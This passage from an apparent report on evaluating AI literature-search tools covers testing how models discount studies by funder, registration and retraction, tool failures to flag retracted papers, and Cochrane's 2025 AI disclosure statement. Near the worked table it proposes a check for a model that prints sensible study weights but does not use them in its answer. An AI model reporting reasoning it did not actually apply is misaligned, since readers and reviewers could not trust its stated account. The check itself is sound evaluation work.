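Replications provide outcomes that the original investigators couldn't influence. A tester could show a model the original papers, ask how likely each finding is to replicate, and compute the Brier score of its answers. Chauhan cites two possible sources: the 100 psychology studies, of which about 36% replicated, and 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies, of which 11 replicated. Both sets are small for measuring the effect of provenance. Even if 50 of the psychology studies had one kind of funder and 50 another, the difference between their replication rates would be uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. A fall of that size, from 36% to 17%, is worth 4.4 decibans, so smaller discounts would be hard to detect.

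Large trials can serve the same purpose in medicine. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* uses large trials of each COVID-19 treatment as the standard for judging small ones. A tester could show a model only the small trials and compare its answer with the large trials' results. However, a large trial can have the same flaws as the small ones and may enrol different patients.

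Registries can show what is missing from the published record, as they did for the 74 antidepressant trials, but they are less complete than that example suggests. In Dechartres and colleagues' sample, investigators had registered 70% of the trials, but only 23% before the trials began. A registry also can't show whether a sponsor chose a weak comparison drug.

Because these standards are so uncertain, a tester can judge the order of a model's discounts more confidently than their size. A model should discount a manufacturer's positive trial more than its null one, and an unblinded trial more when patients report their own symptoms than when a machine measures a virus. A model that gets these comparisons wrong has failed, whatever the size of its discounts. It is fairer to judge the size against a range than against a single target, except in simulated trials where the tester sets the bias.

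### Making provenance visible

A model can't discount a study for a flaw that its search tool doesn't show. Retraction is the simplest example. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a tamoxifen paper that was retracted in May 2025, and both PubMed and the publisher's page clearly showed the retraction.

Better data can improve a tool quickly. In MIT Technology Review's 2025 test with 21 retracted papers, Consensus cited 18 without noting the retractions. Its company then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch, and in August Consensus cited only five of the same papers. A test on new papers would show how well the improvement extends beyond those 21. Elicit removes papers that the research catalogue OpenAlex marks as retracted, which keeps them out of its answers. But a user who has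 already read a retracted paper elsewhere gets no warning, so a visible notice seems better.

Other tools did worse in independent tests. Tay found that scite Assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised a well-publicised retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. In Labenbacher and colleagues' test, OpenEvidence, the search tool for doctors, was fully correct in 2 of 13 cases. McGill University's review of Consensus quotes the company's promise that "Every paper we cite is guaranteed to be real". That promise rules out invented papers but not retracted or badly flawed ones.

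These retraction tests didn't examine whether a tool shows who funded a study, when the investigators registered it, or how much weight the tool gave it. Software exists to supply much of this information. InfluenceMapper extracts funders, RegCheck compares papers with registrations, and Aggregator groups reports of the same trial. A search tool could store their results in separate fields for each trial: its registration number and date, all its reports, the funder and what the funder controlled, and the date of the last retraction check. Each field should link to the passage or record it came from, so that readers can correct errors.

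A model could then show the arithmetic behind its answer. For example, a search on the flu drug might find three reports. Two cover the same positive trial by the manufacturer, with the sponsor influence and poor conduct from the earlier table. The third covers a sound, publicly funded trial with a null result.

| Trial | Reports found | Weight at face value | Discount | Weight counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
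| Manufacturer's trial | 2 | 12.0 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Public trial | 1 | −6.8 | 0 | −6.8 |

The total of −2.5 decibans lowers the chance that the drug works from a starting value of 20% to about 12%. A tool that treated the three reports as separate trials and applied no discount would give 93%. A reader who thinks 7.7 is too harsh can replace it in the table and see how the result changes.

A model could also print sensible weights but not use them in its answer. To check, the tester can remove the manufacturer's trial and ask again. If the model used the 4.3 decibans it printed for that trial, its log-odds should fall by about that much.

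### The 2025 guidance from Cochrane and its partners

Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) set out some rules for how reviewers disclose their use of AI. The rules appear in a joint position statement from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organisations that publish evidence reviews. The statement supports the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. According to slides from the National Academies, the RAISE team posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in summer 2025.

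Under the statement, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI's work. Reviewers must declare any use of AI to make or suggest judgements, including risk-of-bias ratings, GRADE ratings and summaries of the strength of the evidence. The declaration should give the tool's name, version and date of use, the reasons for trusting it, and its known limitations.

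The review should also state who funded the tool and whether the reviewers have an interest in it. Flemyng and colleagues thus ask readers to consider the provenance of the software as well as that of the studies. They want developers to publish their evaluations in full, and advise reviewers to look for tests by researchers with no stake in the tool's performance. When reviewers aren't sure a tool suits their topic, they may need to pilot it on their own material first.

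The statement neither sets a minimum accuracy for risk-of-bias ratings or any other task nor calls for developers to test whether a tool's conclusions respond to funding or study flaws. A tool could meet the disclosure rules and still apply only 29% of the right discount, if its developers published whatever evaluations they had. Cochrane lists "exploring acceptable AI accuracy standards" among its current projects.
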